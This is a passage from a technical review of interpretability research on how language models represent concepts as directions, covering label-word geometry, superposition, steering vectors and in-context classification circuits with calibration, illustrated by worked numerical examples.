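Most separable concepts were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product. Ordinary cosine similarity also did fairly well in LLaMA-2, which surprised the experimenters. However, it made word frequency look related to many separable concepts in that model, and it failed to capture meaning in Gemma-2B. Label words differ in frequency, so the raw cosine between two label directions may partly measure how common the words are.

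Adding the male-to-female steering direction after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. This edit acts on the last layer, where adding a vector s changes the logit difference between any two words A and B by exactly s · (u_A − u_B), where u_A and u_B are their unembedding vectors. Its success is therefore evidence about the unembedding vectors, not about how earlier layers compute gender. Adding one fixed vector to every final hidden state has the same effect on the choice between two labels as calibration, because it shifts their logit difference by a constant.

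*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that defining concepts by word pairs also has limits. No pair of words expresses truthfulness, and one pair may fit several concepts. For example, "positive" and "negative" can describe numbers, electric charges and medical tests.

### Three labels need a triangle

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the account to categories such as mammal, bird and fish. They start with a vector for a single property, such as being an animal. This vector should raise the score of every animal word equally. Otherwise, making animal words more likely would also make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". Every animal word must therefore have the same inner product with the vector, and with a suitable choice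 of origin every other word has an inner product of zero. The size of the animal words' inner product gives the vector a natural length as well as a direction.

Since each class now has a definite vector, the classes are the corners of a shape. If the model can produce every possible distribution over k classes, this shape must be a simplex with k − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes or a tetrahedron for four. Three classes on one line would not be enough, because moving along the line could not change the probability of one class while keeping the odds between the other two fixed.

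Consider reviews with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". It is tempting to put "neutral" halfway between the other two. But its logit would then always be the average of theirs, so it could never be the highest, and a model without an output bias term could never choose it. Suppose instead that

u_positive = (2, 0), u_negative = (−2, 0), u_neutral = (0, 3)

For h = (0.5, 1), the logits for "positive", "negative" and "neutral" are 1, −1 and 3, and "neutral" gets 87% of the probability shared by the three labels. Changing h to (0.5, 0) lowers the "neutral" logit to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged, so "positive" becomes the most likely label with 67%. The odds of "positive" over "negative" are 7.4 to 1 in both cases. The label subspace has two dimensions, one for whether the opinion is positive or negative and one for whether the review expresses an opinion at all. Label-word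 bias in this task is therefore a pair of numbers, and calibration has to estimate both.

Classifier theory predicts a similar shape for the hidden states. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes earlier work in which the final-layer representations of each class converge on a corner of a simplex, an effect called neural collapse. Later theory derives a similar structure for next-word prediction.

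Park and colleagues tested Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words. The held-out words had projections onto that vector close to the predicted value, while random words had projections near zero. Shuffling the unembedding vectors among the words destroyed the pattern.

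They also predicted that adding a vector for a broad category would not affect choices within it. Adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06 on average. However, the reptile-mammal change had a standard deviation of 1.2, and a shift of that size moves a pair of words from even odds to about 77% and 23%. The prediction holds well for category averages but less well for single words, which a label classifier uses.

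*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right angles and polytopes in both papers "occur practically everywhere, even at places they should not". This is a serious objection to the triangles, since three random vectors in 2,048 dimensions also form a triangle. The right angles have better support. Kiho Park replied that some of them do arise merely because every mammal word is also an animal word. But when the experimenters estimated each category from a separate random sample of its words, the right angles disappeared for shuffled vectors and remained for the real ones. None of this affects the argument about "neutral", which depends only on how logits work.

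### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, trace linear structure to two parts of next-word training. The softmax relates log-odds to inner products, and gradient descent, which adjusts the weights, tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

A simple case shows how the softmax contributes. Suppose the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are twice those of "woman" over "man" in every context. If the hidden states vary in every dimension, u_queen − u_king must be exactly twice u_woman − u_man. More generally, word pairs whose log-odds stay proportional across contexts must have parallel differences. In real text the log-odds are only approximately proportional, which is one reason to expect the directions to be approximate too.

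*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives an explanation based on the architecture. Attention, like the output layer, reads hidden states through linear maps. If a model reads a feature from the hidden state h as w · h, two hidden states with the same reading can differ only at right angles to w. The information that matters for this reading therefore lies along the same direction in every context. This argument assumes that the model reads the feature linearly, so it cannot show that every feature has a fixed direction.

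To see what happens without a linear output layer, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with an MLP as its output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in circles, and in those runs the probe also succeeded. A non-linear output layer evidently allows linear structure but does not require it.

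Saurez and colleagues also compared the representation of a class name, such as "France", with those of descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama-3 8B, the name resembled descriptions of its own class more than those of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset. This suggests that a label word's direction also appears in texts that never mention the word. Their theorem makes the stricter prediction that the name's vector is proportional to the feature's direction.

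Neither theory explains all the observations. Lee and colleagues note that probes and steering often work best near the middle of the network, whereas the mathematical results are about the last layer. They also cite work in which a linear map could recover a country's capital from a model's hidden state, but not a company's chief executive. Whether the map worked correlated with how often the two names appeared together in the training data.

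### Features that do not fit on one line

Days of the week are the best-known counterexample to the idea that every feature is a single direction. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange days, and also months, in a circle. To see why one direction is not enough, number the days from Monday = 0 and place day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Moving forward two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a full turn. On the horizontal axis, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, 0.62. On the vertical axis all seven values differ, but their order is Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday, so no fixed step along that axis means "one day later".

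The output layer can still identify the correct day from the circle, because that day gets the highest logit if each day's unembedding vector points to that day's place. Two dimensions are therefore enough for seven labels, whereas a simplex would need six. However, two dimensions limit which kinds of uncertainty the model can represent. In this plane, any state that gives Monday and Thursday equal logits gives some other day a higher one, so an even split between just those two is impossible. The model would need more dimensions to keep both as leading candidates.

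Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The circle refutes the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a nonlinear feature is not one of the "some". Yao and colleagues add that a plane is as much a linear object as a line, so a two-dimensional feature is compatible with a broader form of linearity.

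Some information is not encoded as a direction or a plane. Lee and colleagues cite recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric layers, where distance from the centre represents the position. No direction or plane separates an inner layer from the one around it.

The individual coordinates of a hidden state may mean slightly more than randomly rotated ones, which complicates the view that only directions matter. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched single coordinates between pairs of language models. They found an average correlation of 0.27 for the original coordinates and 0.25 after random rotation. The gap is tiny, but it appeared in all 12 pairs.

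### When one direction steers poorly

A common way to build a steering vector is to average the differences between hidden states for answers that show a behaviour and answers that do not. Braun (2025) examined this method in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama-2 7B-Chat. Earlier work had found that the method worked on some of these sets and failed on others, and that within a set it could push individual answers the wrong way.

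Two measurements that can be made before steering the model predicted where steering would be reliable: how closely the individual differences agreed in direction, and how well the steering direction separated the two kinds of answer. Braun also built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, so a successful steering vector is not necessarily the model's only direction for that behaviour.

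Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates a non-linear representation. The circle shows how this could happen. A vector that moves Monday to Tuesday does not move Thursday to Friday, and the one-day steps around the whole week average to zero. But the differences would also point in different directions if the model represented the behaviour only weakly, or if the questions in a set tested several behaviours at once. We can use the measurements to tell when to distrust a steering vector, but not to tell which of these is the cause.

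### What survives if some features need several dimensions

The formula for the separation holds even if the model computed the final hidden state from a circular representation or something more complicated, so calibration remains valid. Linear probes with enough outputs to cover the subspace still work, as do interventions that replace a whole subspace.

Conclusions from deleting a single direction are less reliable. After the horizontal axis of the circle is deleted, the vertical axis still distinguishes all seven days, so a later layer could recover the day and leave the output unchanged. The failure of a single steering vector also does not show that the concept is missing from the state.

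Lee and colleagues propose that every claim of linearity should name the model, layer, feature and data, and state whether the model uses the feature or the feature is merely readable. By that standard, "sentiment is a direction" becomes many separate claims, and evidence for one only weakly supports another. Features that need several dimensions use up the hidden state's d dimensions sooner, unless their subspaces overlap.

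## How a hidden state holds more features than it has dimensions

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, which is few compared with the topics, names, languages and grammatical roles that occur in text. In feature superposition, a model represents more features than this by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

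### From word senses to toy models

The idea predates large language models. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied GloVe and similar word vectors. Each word has a single vector, even a word like "tie", which can mean a garment, a drawn match or a physical act. They argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

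v_tie ≈ α_1 v_garment + α_2 v_match + α_3 v_act

Each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. This was tested by merging pairs of unrelated words into artificial words with two meanings and comparing the resulting vectors with the predicted ones. The average cosine similarity between the GloVe vectors and the predictions was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000.

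The vector for "tie" alone doesn't reveal its senses, because one can split a vector into a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues got around this by requiring every word's vector to be a sum of a few directions from one shared list. For instance, the vectors for "tie", "shoe" and "jacket" have to share a clothing direction. The list had about 2,000 directions, several times the usual number of dimensions in such vectors. The method works only because each word's vector uses very few of them.

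In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) asked when a neural network would learn overlapping directions by itself. Their small network compresses n features into d dimensions, with n larger than d, and then tries to recover them. If a_j is the strength of feature j and v_j is its direction, the network computes

h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

estimate of a_i = ReLU(v_i · h + c_i)

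where ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and c_i is a learned offset. Training adjusts the directions and offsets to reduce the squared errors of the estimates, each multiplied by the feature's importance. The experimenters also control sparsity, the probability that a feature is inactive. An active feature has a random strength between 0 and 1.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

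We can work out why for two features and one dimension. Let each feature be active with probability p, and let the second have importance I, compared with 1 for the first. If the network drops the second feature and always guesses its average, the expected loss is

I (p/3 − p²/4)

If it gives the features opposite directions, +1 and −1, there is no error when only one is active, because the ReLU removes the negative reading of the other. When both are active they partly cancel, and the expected loss is

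(1 + I) p²/6

Overlap is better when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). If the two features are equally important, each must be active less than 57% of the time. If the second is a tenth as important, the limit falls to 16%. At the limit, the best direction for the second feature jumps from zero to full length. Elhage and colleagues found such jumps in both their calculations and trained networks, and compared them to phase changes in physics. Without the ReLU, their networks never represented more features than dimensions.

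The arrangement also depended on which features occurred together. Features that were active at the same time ended up at right angles where there was room, while mutually exclusive features tended to point in opposite directions. Praise and criticism mostly exclude each other in short reviews, so storing them as opposite directions along one line takes fewer dimensions than giving each its own.

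### Three features in a plane

Suppose a hidden state with two numbers stores three features of a review:

v_French = (1, 0), v_electronics = (−1/2, √3/2), v_sarcastic = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The three vectors each have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −0.5. This is the best arrangement in the toy model for three equally important and equally sparse features. If every active feature has strength 1, the readings v_i · h are as follows.

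| Active features | Readings (French, electronics, sarcastic) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and electronics | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, a threshold at zero removes the interference completely. With two, it still identifies the right features, but at half their true strength. With three, the vectors cancel, and no threshold can recover the features because the state is the same as if none were active.

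A threshold can also miss an active feature whose strength is still recoverable from the readings. If French has strength 1 and electronics 0.4, the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the threshold misses electronics. But subtracting the lowest reading from all three and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 0.4 and 0, which are the true strengths. This works whenever at most two features are active.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate why that condition is needed by using the same three vectors for red, green and blue. A dark red and a salmon pink then have identical states, because the salmon is the dark red plus equal amounts of all three colours. Banning mixtures of all three removes the ambiguity, but the state then can't represent salmon.

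The offset c_i becomes useful in a pentagon because some of the interference is positive, whereas in the triangle it is all negative. When one feature is active, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. An offset of −0.31 brings the neighbours down to zero and leaves 0.69 for the active feature, which the network can scale back up to 1. The correction fails when two features that are not neighbours are active. Each of them reads 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62. After the offset, the two active features fall below zero and the inactive one still reads 0.31, so the network detects only the inactive feature.

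### How many features fit

Two random directions usually overlap far less in thousands of dimensions than in a plane. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in magnitude. The number of features that fit depends on how many are active at once and how they are read.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes storing features linearly from reading them linearly, which people often treat as the same thing. Features are stored linearly if the hidden state h is the sum of each feature's direction multiplied by its strength, as in the toy model. They can be read linearly if each feature also has a probe vector whose inner product with h gives the feature's strength to within a small error ε. The subtraction that recovered 1, 0.4 and 0 above is not a linear reading, because it depends on which reading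 is lowest.

Suppose at most k of the n features are active at once. Up to constant factors, the number of dimensions required is:

| How one reads the features | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| By any method | k log(n/k) | not part of their analysis |
| Linearly | k² log n | (k²/log k) log(n/k) |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and the second row is a new result. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but linear reading works only when far fewer features are active.

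Random directions are enough to reach k² log n. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can disturb any reading by at most ε in total. The proof by Garg and colleagues implies that such directions exist for n up to about

exp(d ε² / 4k²)

With 4,096 dimensions, five active features and an allowed error of 0.5, the formula gives about 28,000 features. Doubling the dimensions raises the number to nearly 800 million. But with ten active features and the original 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives only 12, far fewer than the 4,096 that directions at right angles would allow. These numbers are guarantees for one simple construction, and real capacity may be higher, but they show how strongly capacity depends on sparsity.

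To prove that roughly k² dimensions are also necessary, Garg and colleagues consider a table of every probe's response to every feature. Each probe should respond with about 1 to its own feature and about 0 to the others. However, having only d dimensions limits how closely a table with many more than d rows can match that pattern. If d is too small, some probe responds noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so when those k features are active together, the resulting errors add up.

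A threshold does not improve this bound, even if features are either on or off and the probe only has to tell which. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if a feature's reading is sometimes higher when it is off than when it is on, no offset can separate the two cases. Superposition required a ReLU in the toy models because their loss adds up the squared errors over all features, including the many inactive ones whose small errors the ReLU removes. Garg and colleagues instead allow a small error on every feature.

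The k² bounds also assume the worst combination of active features. In a random combination, positive and negative interference partly cancel. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for on/off features and well-spread directions, a ReLU with a suitable offset can identify nearly every random combination of up to about d/log n features. A guarantee for every combination holds only up to about √d features. Ignoring constants, a state with 4,096 dimensions and a million features could handle nearly every random combination of up to roughly 300 active features, and every combination of up to 64.

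A probe and its feature can point in different directions, just as a concept's reading and steering directions can. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme example in which all the features point in nearly the same direction but can still be read. Measuring interference therefore requires comparing probes with features, because the angle between two features is not enough to determine it.

### Evidence from trained language models

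The theorems show what is possible, but trained models may not work this way. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence by studying compound words. Its models received "social security" as two tokens, so some layer had to recognize the pair. Word pairs are good candidates for superposition because there are far more of them than neurons (the individual units of an MLP), and only one pair can end at any given token.

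For each of 21 two-word compounds, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to the compound but not to other pairs containing only one of its words. These neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the summed activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. They believed this was the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model.

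The evidence concerns neurons inside the MLP, not the hidden state. Needing several neurons to detect a feature also doesn't prove superposition, since the feature may be a combination of simpler features. For example, a model could detect living female footballers by combining separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football". The same study found neurons that appeared to respond only to French text, so models may give some features their own neurons.

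The vectors of the label words overlap too. The unembedding vectors of more than 50,000 tokens can't all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured these overlaps in four families of models and found an average squared overlap of roughly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. Random vectors have the same average, so the measurement shows that words share dimensions, but not that training arranged their vectors carefully.

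More recent evidence comes from how models respond to small disturbances. If a model computes with overlapping features, interference could build up from layer to layer unless the model removes it, which requires treating feature directions differently from other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested for this difference in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated the hidden state at layer 2 towards a chosen direction by increasing angles and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect, so they recorded the angle at which the change passed a threshold. They then repeated the test with mixtures of two directions.

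Let s_1 and s_2 be the parts of a disturbance along the two directions, each divided by the amount that reaches the threshold alone. The experimenters fitted the curve

s_1^p + s_2^p = 1

to the disturbances that just reached the threshold. If p is 2, only the overall size matters and neither direction is special. If p is larger, a mixture needs a stronger push than either direction alone, which is what error correction along feature directions should produce.

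In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". It averaged 2.28 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Random directions averaged 2.03, and the strictest control, differences between randomly paired hidden states, averaged 2.05. The contrasting-prompt directions also gave values above 2 in five other models, and p fell towards 2 as the experimenters rotated these directions further.

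The effect is small. For two equally sensitive directions, a p of 2.42 means an even mixture must be about 6% larger than a disturbance along one direction to have the same effect. Poor estimates of the feature directions may partly explain this. In a toy network with known features, the true directions gave a p between 3 and 3.4, but directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6.

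The controls make a good case that these models respond specially to certain directions, but they do not show that the models have more such directions than dimensions. The contrasting-prompt results come from 33 concepts, and the experimenters used only pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1. The results bear on superposition because a response with p = 2 can't favour more than d directions, while a response with a higher p can. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also point out that something other than error correction may cause the resistance to small disturbances. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with a high p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

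### How interference could favour a label word

Interference could affect classification because the separation is itself a linear reading of the hidden state. Replacing h with the sum of its features gives

separation = Σ_j a_j (u_A − u_B) · v_j

If feature j has the same strength for every text, its term is the same for every text and forms part of the label-word bias. A feature whose strength varies contributes through its average, so over a balanced set of texts the whole bias is

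Σ_j mean(a_j) (u_A − u_B) · v_j

In the triangle, suppose u_A − u_B is (1, 0) and sentiment is stored along that direction, with strength +1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones. Suppose the direction (−1/2, √3/2) now means "the prompt asks about an Amazon product", with strength 3 for every review. This feature adds −1.5 to each separation. Favourable reviews then score −0.5 and unfavourable ones −2.5, so the model labels every review "negative". Subtracting the mean separation, −1.5, restores the scores to +1 and −1.

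The algebra holds if the hidden state is a sum of features, but how much interference contributes to label-word bias in real models is unknown. A search of arXiv found no study that measures this.

By a rough estimate, chance overlap would have only a modest effect. If feature directions are random relative to u_A − u_B, twenty constant features of strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions would typically add about 7% (√20/64) as much as a sentiment feature of strength 1 that lies exactly along u_A − u_B. To hide a review's sentiment completely, the constant features would have to be much stronger or more numerous, or overlap with u_A − u_B more than they would by chance.

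Few features seem to be active all the time in ordinary text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the most frequently active features in GPT-2 small were active on only about 20% to 40% of tokens, and that several of them tracked position in the text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found that such features have real functions and that some act directly on the output. Classification differs from ordinary text because the model gives every answer at the end of the same template, so features that describe the template can be active for every review even if they are rare elsewhere.

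When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features in a toy model active more often than the others, the directions of the others moved away from it. This suggests that training limits interference from features that are common everywhere. The same would not hold for a feature that is rare in training but constant in one person's prompt.

Word frequency is a simpler explanation for a constant term in the separation, and it doesn't require interference. A model predicts text better if it has learned which words are common. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) identifies a bias parameter that makes common words more likely and rare words less likely. The parameter is near the output of GPT-2 and BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. A parameter like this can add a constant to the separation of two words that differ in frequency. The overlap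 between its vector and u_A − u_B then improves prediction, so a constant term alone is not evidence of interference.

The learned prior has better support because researchers have found a parameter that implements part of it. But word frequency alone explains too little. In Guo and Yuan's tests, it predicted the winning label no better than chance, and Bhatt and Ivanova's corrections rarely transferred to another prompt format. Either a prior that depends on the prompt or interference from the template's features could explain both results.

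To distinguish a learned prior from interference, experimenters could train small models on text in which two invented label words appear equally often and in equally varied contexts, then test them on prompt templates absent from training. A learned prior would not favour either word. Interference could still favour one, but which one should vary between training runs, and the preference should shrink as the hidden state's width d grows, roughly as 1/√d if the overlaps are random. Other accidents of training could also favour one word at random, so the effect of width would be more informative than the variation between runs.

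Researchers could run a similar test in an existing model by using a sparse autoencoder to find the features that are active for every review, then deleting only the part of each that lies along u_A − u_B. This should make the labels more balanced whether the deleted part was a useful prior or interference, but the two cases should differ in ordinary text where the same features are active. If it was a useful prior, the model should become worse at predicting the two label words there. If it was interference, the predictions should stay the same or improve.

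## How examples in a prompt connect the hidden state to the label words

The direction u_A − u_B is fixed, so worked examples can improve a classification only by changing the hidden state at the answer position so that the classes differ along it. The label words need not be related to the task. If a prompt labels favourable reviews "foo" and unfavourable ones "bar", a model can often continue the pattern, although its training is unlikely to have connected u_foo − u_bar with praise.

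### Encoding, merging and retrieving

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) breaks in-context classification into three steps. A prompt for this task might list several reviews, each followed by "Label:" and a label word, with the last label word missing.

In the encoding step, the model gathers the content of each review at the colon just before its label. To check this, the experimenters compared hidden states in Llama 3 70B with vectors from BGE M3, a model built to represent whole sentences. For each of 512 texts, they found the 64 most similar texts by each method and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for the hidden state at the colon than for those at the other tokens they tried. It developed over roughly the first 28 of Llama's 80 layers and was greater when more examples came before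 the text. A linear classifier could also predict the text's class from the colon's hidden state.

In the merging step, attention heads copy this content from the colon to the label word that follows. The state at "positive" then represents both the word and the review it labels. The copying doesn't depend on whether the label is right. When the experimenters replaced correct labels with wrong ones, almost the same number of heads in each layer did the copying. Heads also copied from one token to the next elsewhere in the prompt, so the copying seems to be a general behaviour learned in pretraining that happens to be useful here.

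In the retrieval step, heads at the final colon compare the new review with the merged states at the earlier label words and copy information from those that match. If the new review resembles the favourable examples, most of the copied information comes from "positive", which raises that word's logit. Researchers call heads of this kind induction heads. Before the softmax, a head's attention to the i-th label word depends on

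score_i = h_qᵀ M h_i

where h_q is the state at the final colon, h_i is the state at the label word, and M is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. M has low rank, so the head compares the two states only within a small subspace. This turned out to matter. Comparing whole states did a poor job of picking out the correct labels, and so did averaging over all heads, but some individual heads did well. The successful heads overlapped only partly between datasets, which suggests that some of these subspaces serve many tasks and others only a few.

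### Removing the connections

These measurements show that the information is in the right places at the right layers. To test whether the model depends on it, Cho, Kato and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens in Llama 3 8B. Without blocking, the model's average accuracy on six datasets was 68.6% with four examples in the prompt. Blocking a connection in every layer changed accuracy by the following amounts, in percentage points.

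| Blocked connection | Step | Change in accuracy | Same number of random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example texts to their colons | Encoding | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| New text to the final colon | Encoding | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Colons to label words | Merging | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Label words to the final colon | Retrieval | −10.2 | −0.1 |

Without any examples the model scored 50.7%, so the examples added 17.9 points. If the three steps were the only route from the examples to the answer, blocking either merging or retrieval should have removed the whole gain. Blocking retrieval removed a little over half of it, and blocking merging removed about a fifth. The evidence is therefore strong for encoding, fair for retrieval and weak for merging. Cho, Kato and colleagues call the circuit dominant, but these numbers don't really support that for the chain as a whole.

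They suggest several ways around the merge. For instance, the model has already predicted an answer at each earlier colon, so the final colon could copy those predictions, though blocking attention between colons lowered the score by only 1.6 points. The label words can also attend directly to the review. This may explain why blocking the merge had so little effect, but the direct route can't fully replace the one through the colon, because cutting the example texts off from their colons lowered the score by 30 points.

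Prompts whose examples leave out the correct label give better evidence for retrieval. Four such examples lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy to 33.4%, well below its score with no examples. Blocking attention from the final colon to the label words then raised accuracy by 23 points, because it stopped the heads from copying wrong labels.

### A mechanism for three biases

The same circuit could explain the biases that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. More than half of the induction heads did not favour the correct label. Heads that copy equally from all the label words will pass on more of whichever label appears most often in the examples. The bias towards late examples could arise because colons that are close together in the prompt have more similar states, so the final colon matches late examples better.

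The remaining bias appears even when the prompt contains no text to classify. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, part of the last token's embedding reaches the output layer directly, where it can contribute to this bias. Cho, Kato and colleagues replaced the last token, a colon, with other tokens whose embeddings, sent straight to the unembedding, favoured "positive" or "negative" to different degrees. Llama 3 8B's predictions for film reviews shifted in the same direction, and contextual calibration removed the shift. In a related test, replacing the colon with "@" barely changed accuracy on these reviews (91.4% instead of 91.6%), while replacing it with the word "positive" lowered it to 71.5%.

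### Separated classes, wrong words

Retrieval has to do more than tell the classes apart, because the output layer looks at only one direction. Suppose that u_positive − u_negative is (0, 1), so that the separation is just the second number of the hidden state. Four reviews have these states:

| Review | State | Separation | State after a later layer | New separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | (2, 0.5) | +0.5 | (2, 2.5) | +2.5 |
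| Favourable | (2, −0.5) | −0.5 | (2, 1.5) | +1.5 |
| Unfavourable | (−2, 0.5) | +0.5 | (−2, −1.5) | −1.5 |
| Unfavourable | (−2, −0.5) | −0.5 | (−2, −2.5) | −2.5 |

The first number distinguishes the classes perfectly, yet comparing the label words classifies only two of the four reviews correctly. Calibration can't help, because the mean separation is already zero and no other threshold gets more than two right: one review of each class scores +0.5 and the other scores −0.5. The later layer in this example adds the first number to the second. This makes the classes no easier to tell apart, but they now differ along the direction that the label words use, and all four verdicts are correct.

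Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry in In-Context Learning*, call these two properties separability and alignment. For a direction w, let S(w) be the share of hidden states that fall on the correct side of a boundary through the origin at right angles to w. They prove that

accuracy ≤ the largest S(w) over all directions w

Accuracy reaches this limit if u_A − u_B points along the best direction and one of the two label words always outscores the rest of the vocabulary. In the table, accuracy rises from 50% to 100% across the later layer, while the limit stays at 100%. The limit applies to uncorrected predictions, because calibration can move the boundary away from the origin.

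The experimenters can't check every direction in a state of thousands of numbers, so they estimate separability by training a linear classifier on half of the states and testing it on the other half. One of their several measures of alignment is the distance between the class averages along u_A − u_B, divided by the spread within each class along that direction. In the four-review example, the distance rises from 0 to 4 while the spread stays at 0.5, so this measure rises from 0 to 8.

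### Where in the network each one grows

Yang and colleagues measured separability and alignment at each layer of Llama2-70B on six datasets, with eight examples in each prompt. Separability rose in the early layers and levelled off at about the point where alignment began to rise. The order was the same in six other models. The layer where this happened depended on the task. When they applied the unembedding to the main directions in which the states varied, "negative" first appeared among the top words at layer 21 of 80 for film reviews, and "objective" at layer 52 for telling subjective from objective sentences.

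Without examples, separability was nearly as high as with them, but alignment stayed low. Increasing the number of examples from 4 to 24 steadily improved alignment but changed separability very little. The model can thus distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones without examples, and the examples mainly connect that difference to the label words.

The accuracy figures make this effect look larger than it is. An answer counts as correct here only if the model ranks the right label word above every other word in its vocabulary. Llama 3 8B scored 0.3% without examples and 76.2% with eight. Random guessing between the labels would do far better than 0.3%, so a large part of the gain comes from getting the model to answer with a label word at all. The alignment measure in the example above also rose, and it doesn't have this problem because it involves only the label words.

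Different attention heads drive the two quantities. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, while induction heads attend from the answer position to the earlier labels. Yang and colleagues removed the 10% of heads that best matched each pattern.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Main effect on the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | |
| Random heads | 79.1% | Almost none |
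| Previous-token heads | 33.1% | Much lower separability |
| Induction heads | 2.5% | Much lower alignment, similar separability |

The result in the third row fits better with the encoding step than with the merging step. Previous-token heads do copy a review's content from the colon to the label word, but this experiment removed them at every position, including inside the reviews, where they help to build up the meaning of a sentence. Removing them also did serious damage when the prompt contained no examples and there was nothing to merge. The 3.4-point loss from blocking only the merge remains the more direct measurement of the merging step.

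The number of directions involved depends on the number of classes, as one would expect if k classes need k − 1 dimensions. Keeping only the ten main directions of variation in the hidden states raised accuracy by more than ten points in some layers shortly after the turning point. On two-class tasks, one direction was sometimes enough. On TREC, which sorts questions into six types, keeping only one or two directions lowered accuracy at every layer.

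### Classifying without the label words

If the hidden states separate the classes well but are badly aligned with the label words, one can classify without the label words. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (Cho, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Hidden Calibration. The method puts each of a set of labelled texts at the end of an ordinary prompt with worked examples and records the last layer's hidden state at the answer position. It averages these states within each class to get a centroid, then assigns a new text to the class whose centroid is nearest to that text's hidden state.

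For two classes with centroids c_A and c_B, the verdict is A if

(c_A − c_B) · h > (|c_A|² − |c_B|²) / 2

where |c| is the length of c. The method therefore replaces u_A − u_B with a direction estimated from data, and it also sets a new threshold. In the four-review example, the original centroids are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and all four reviews are nearest to the right one. By contrast, batch calibration keeps the direction u_A − u_B and only moves the threshold.

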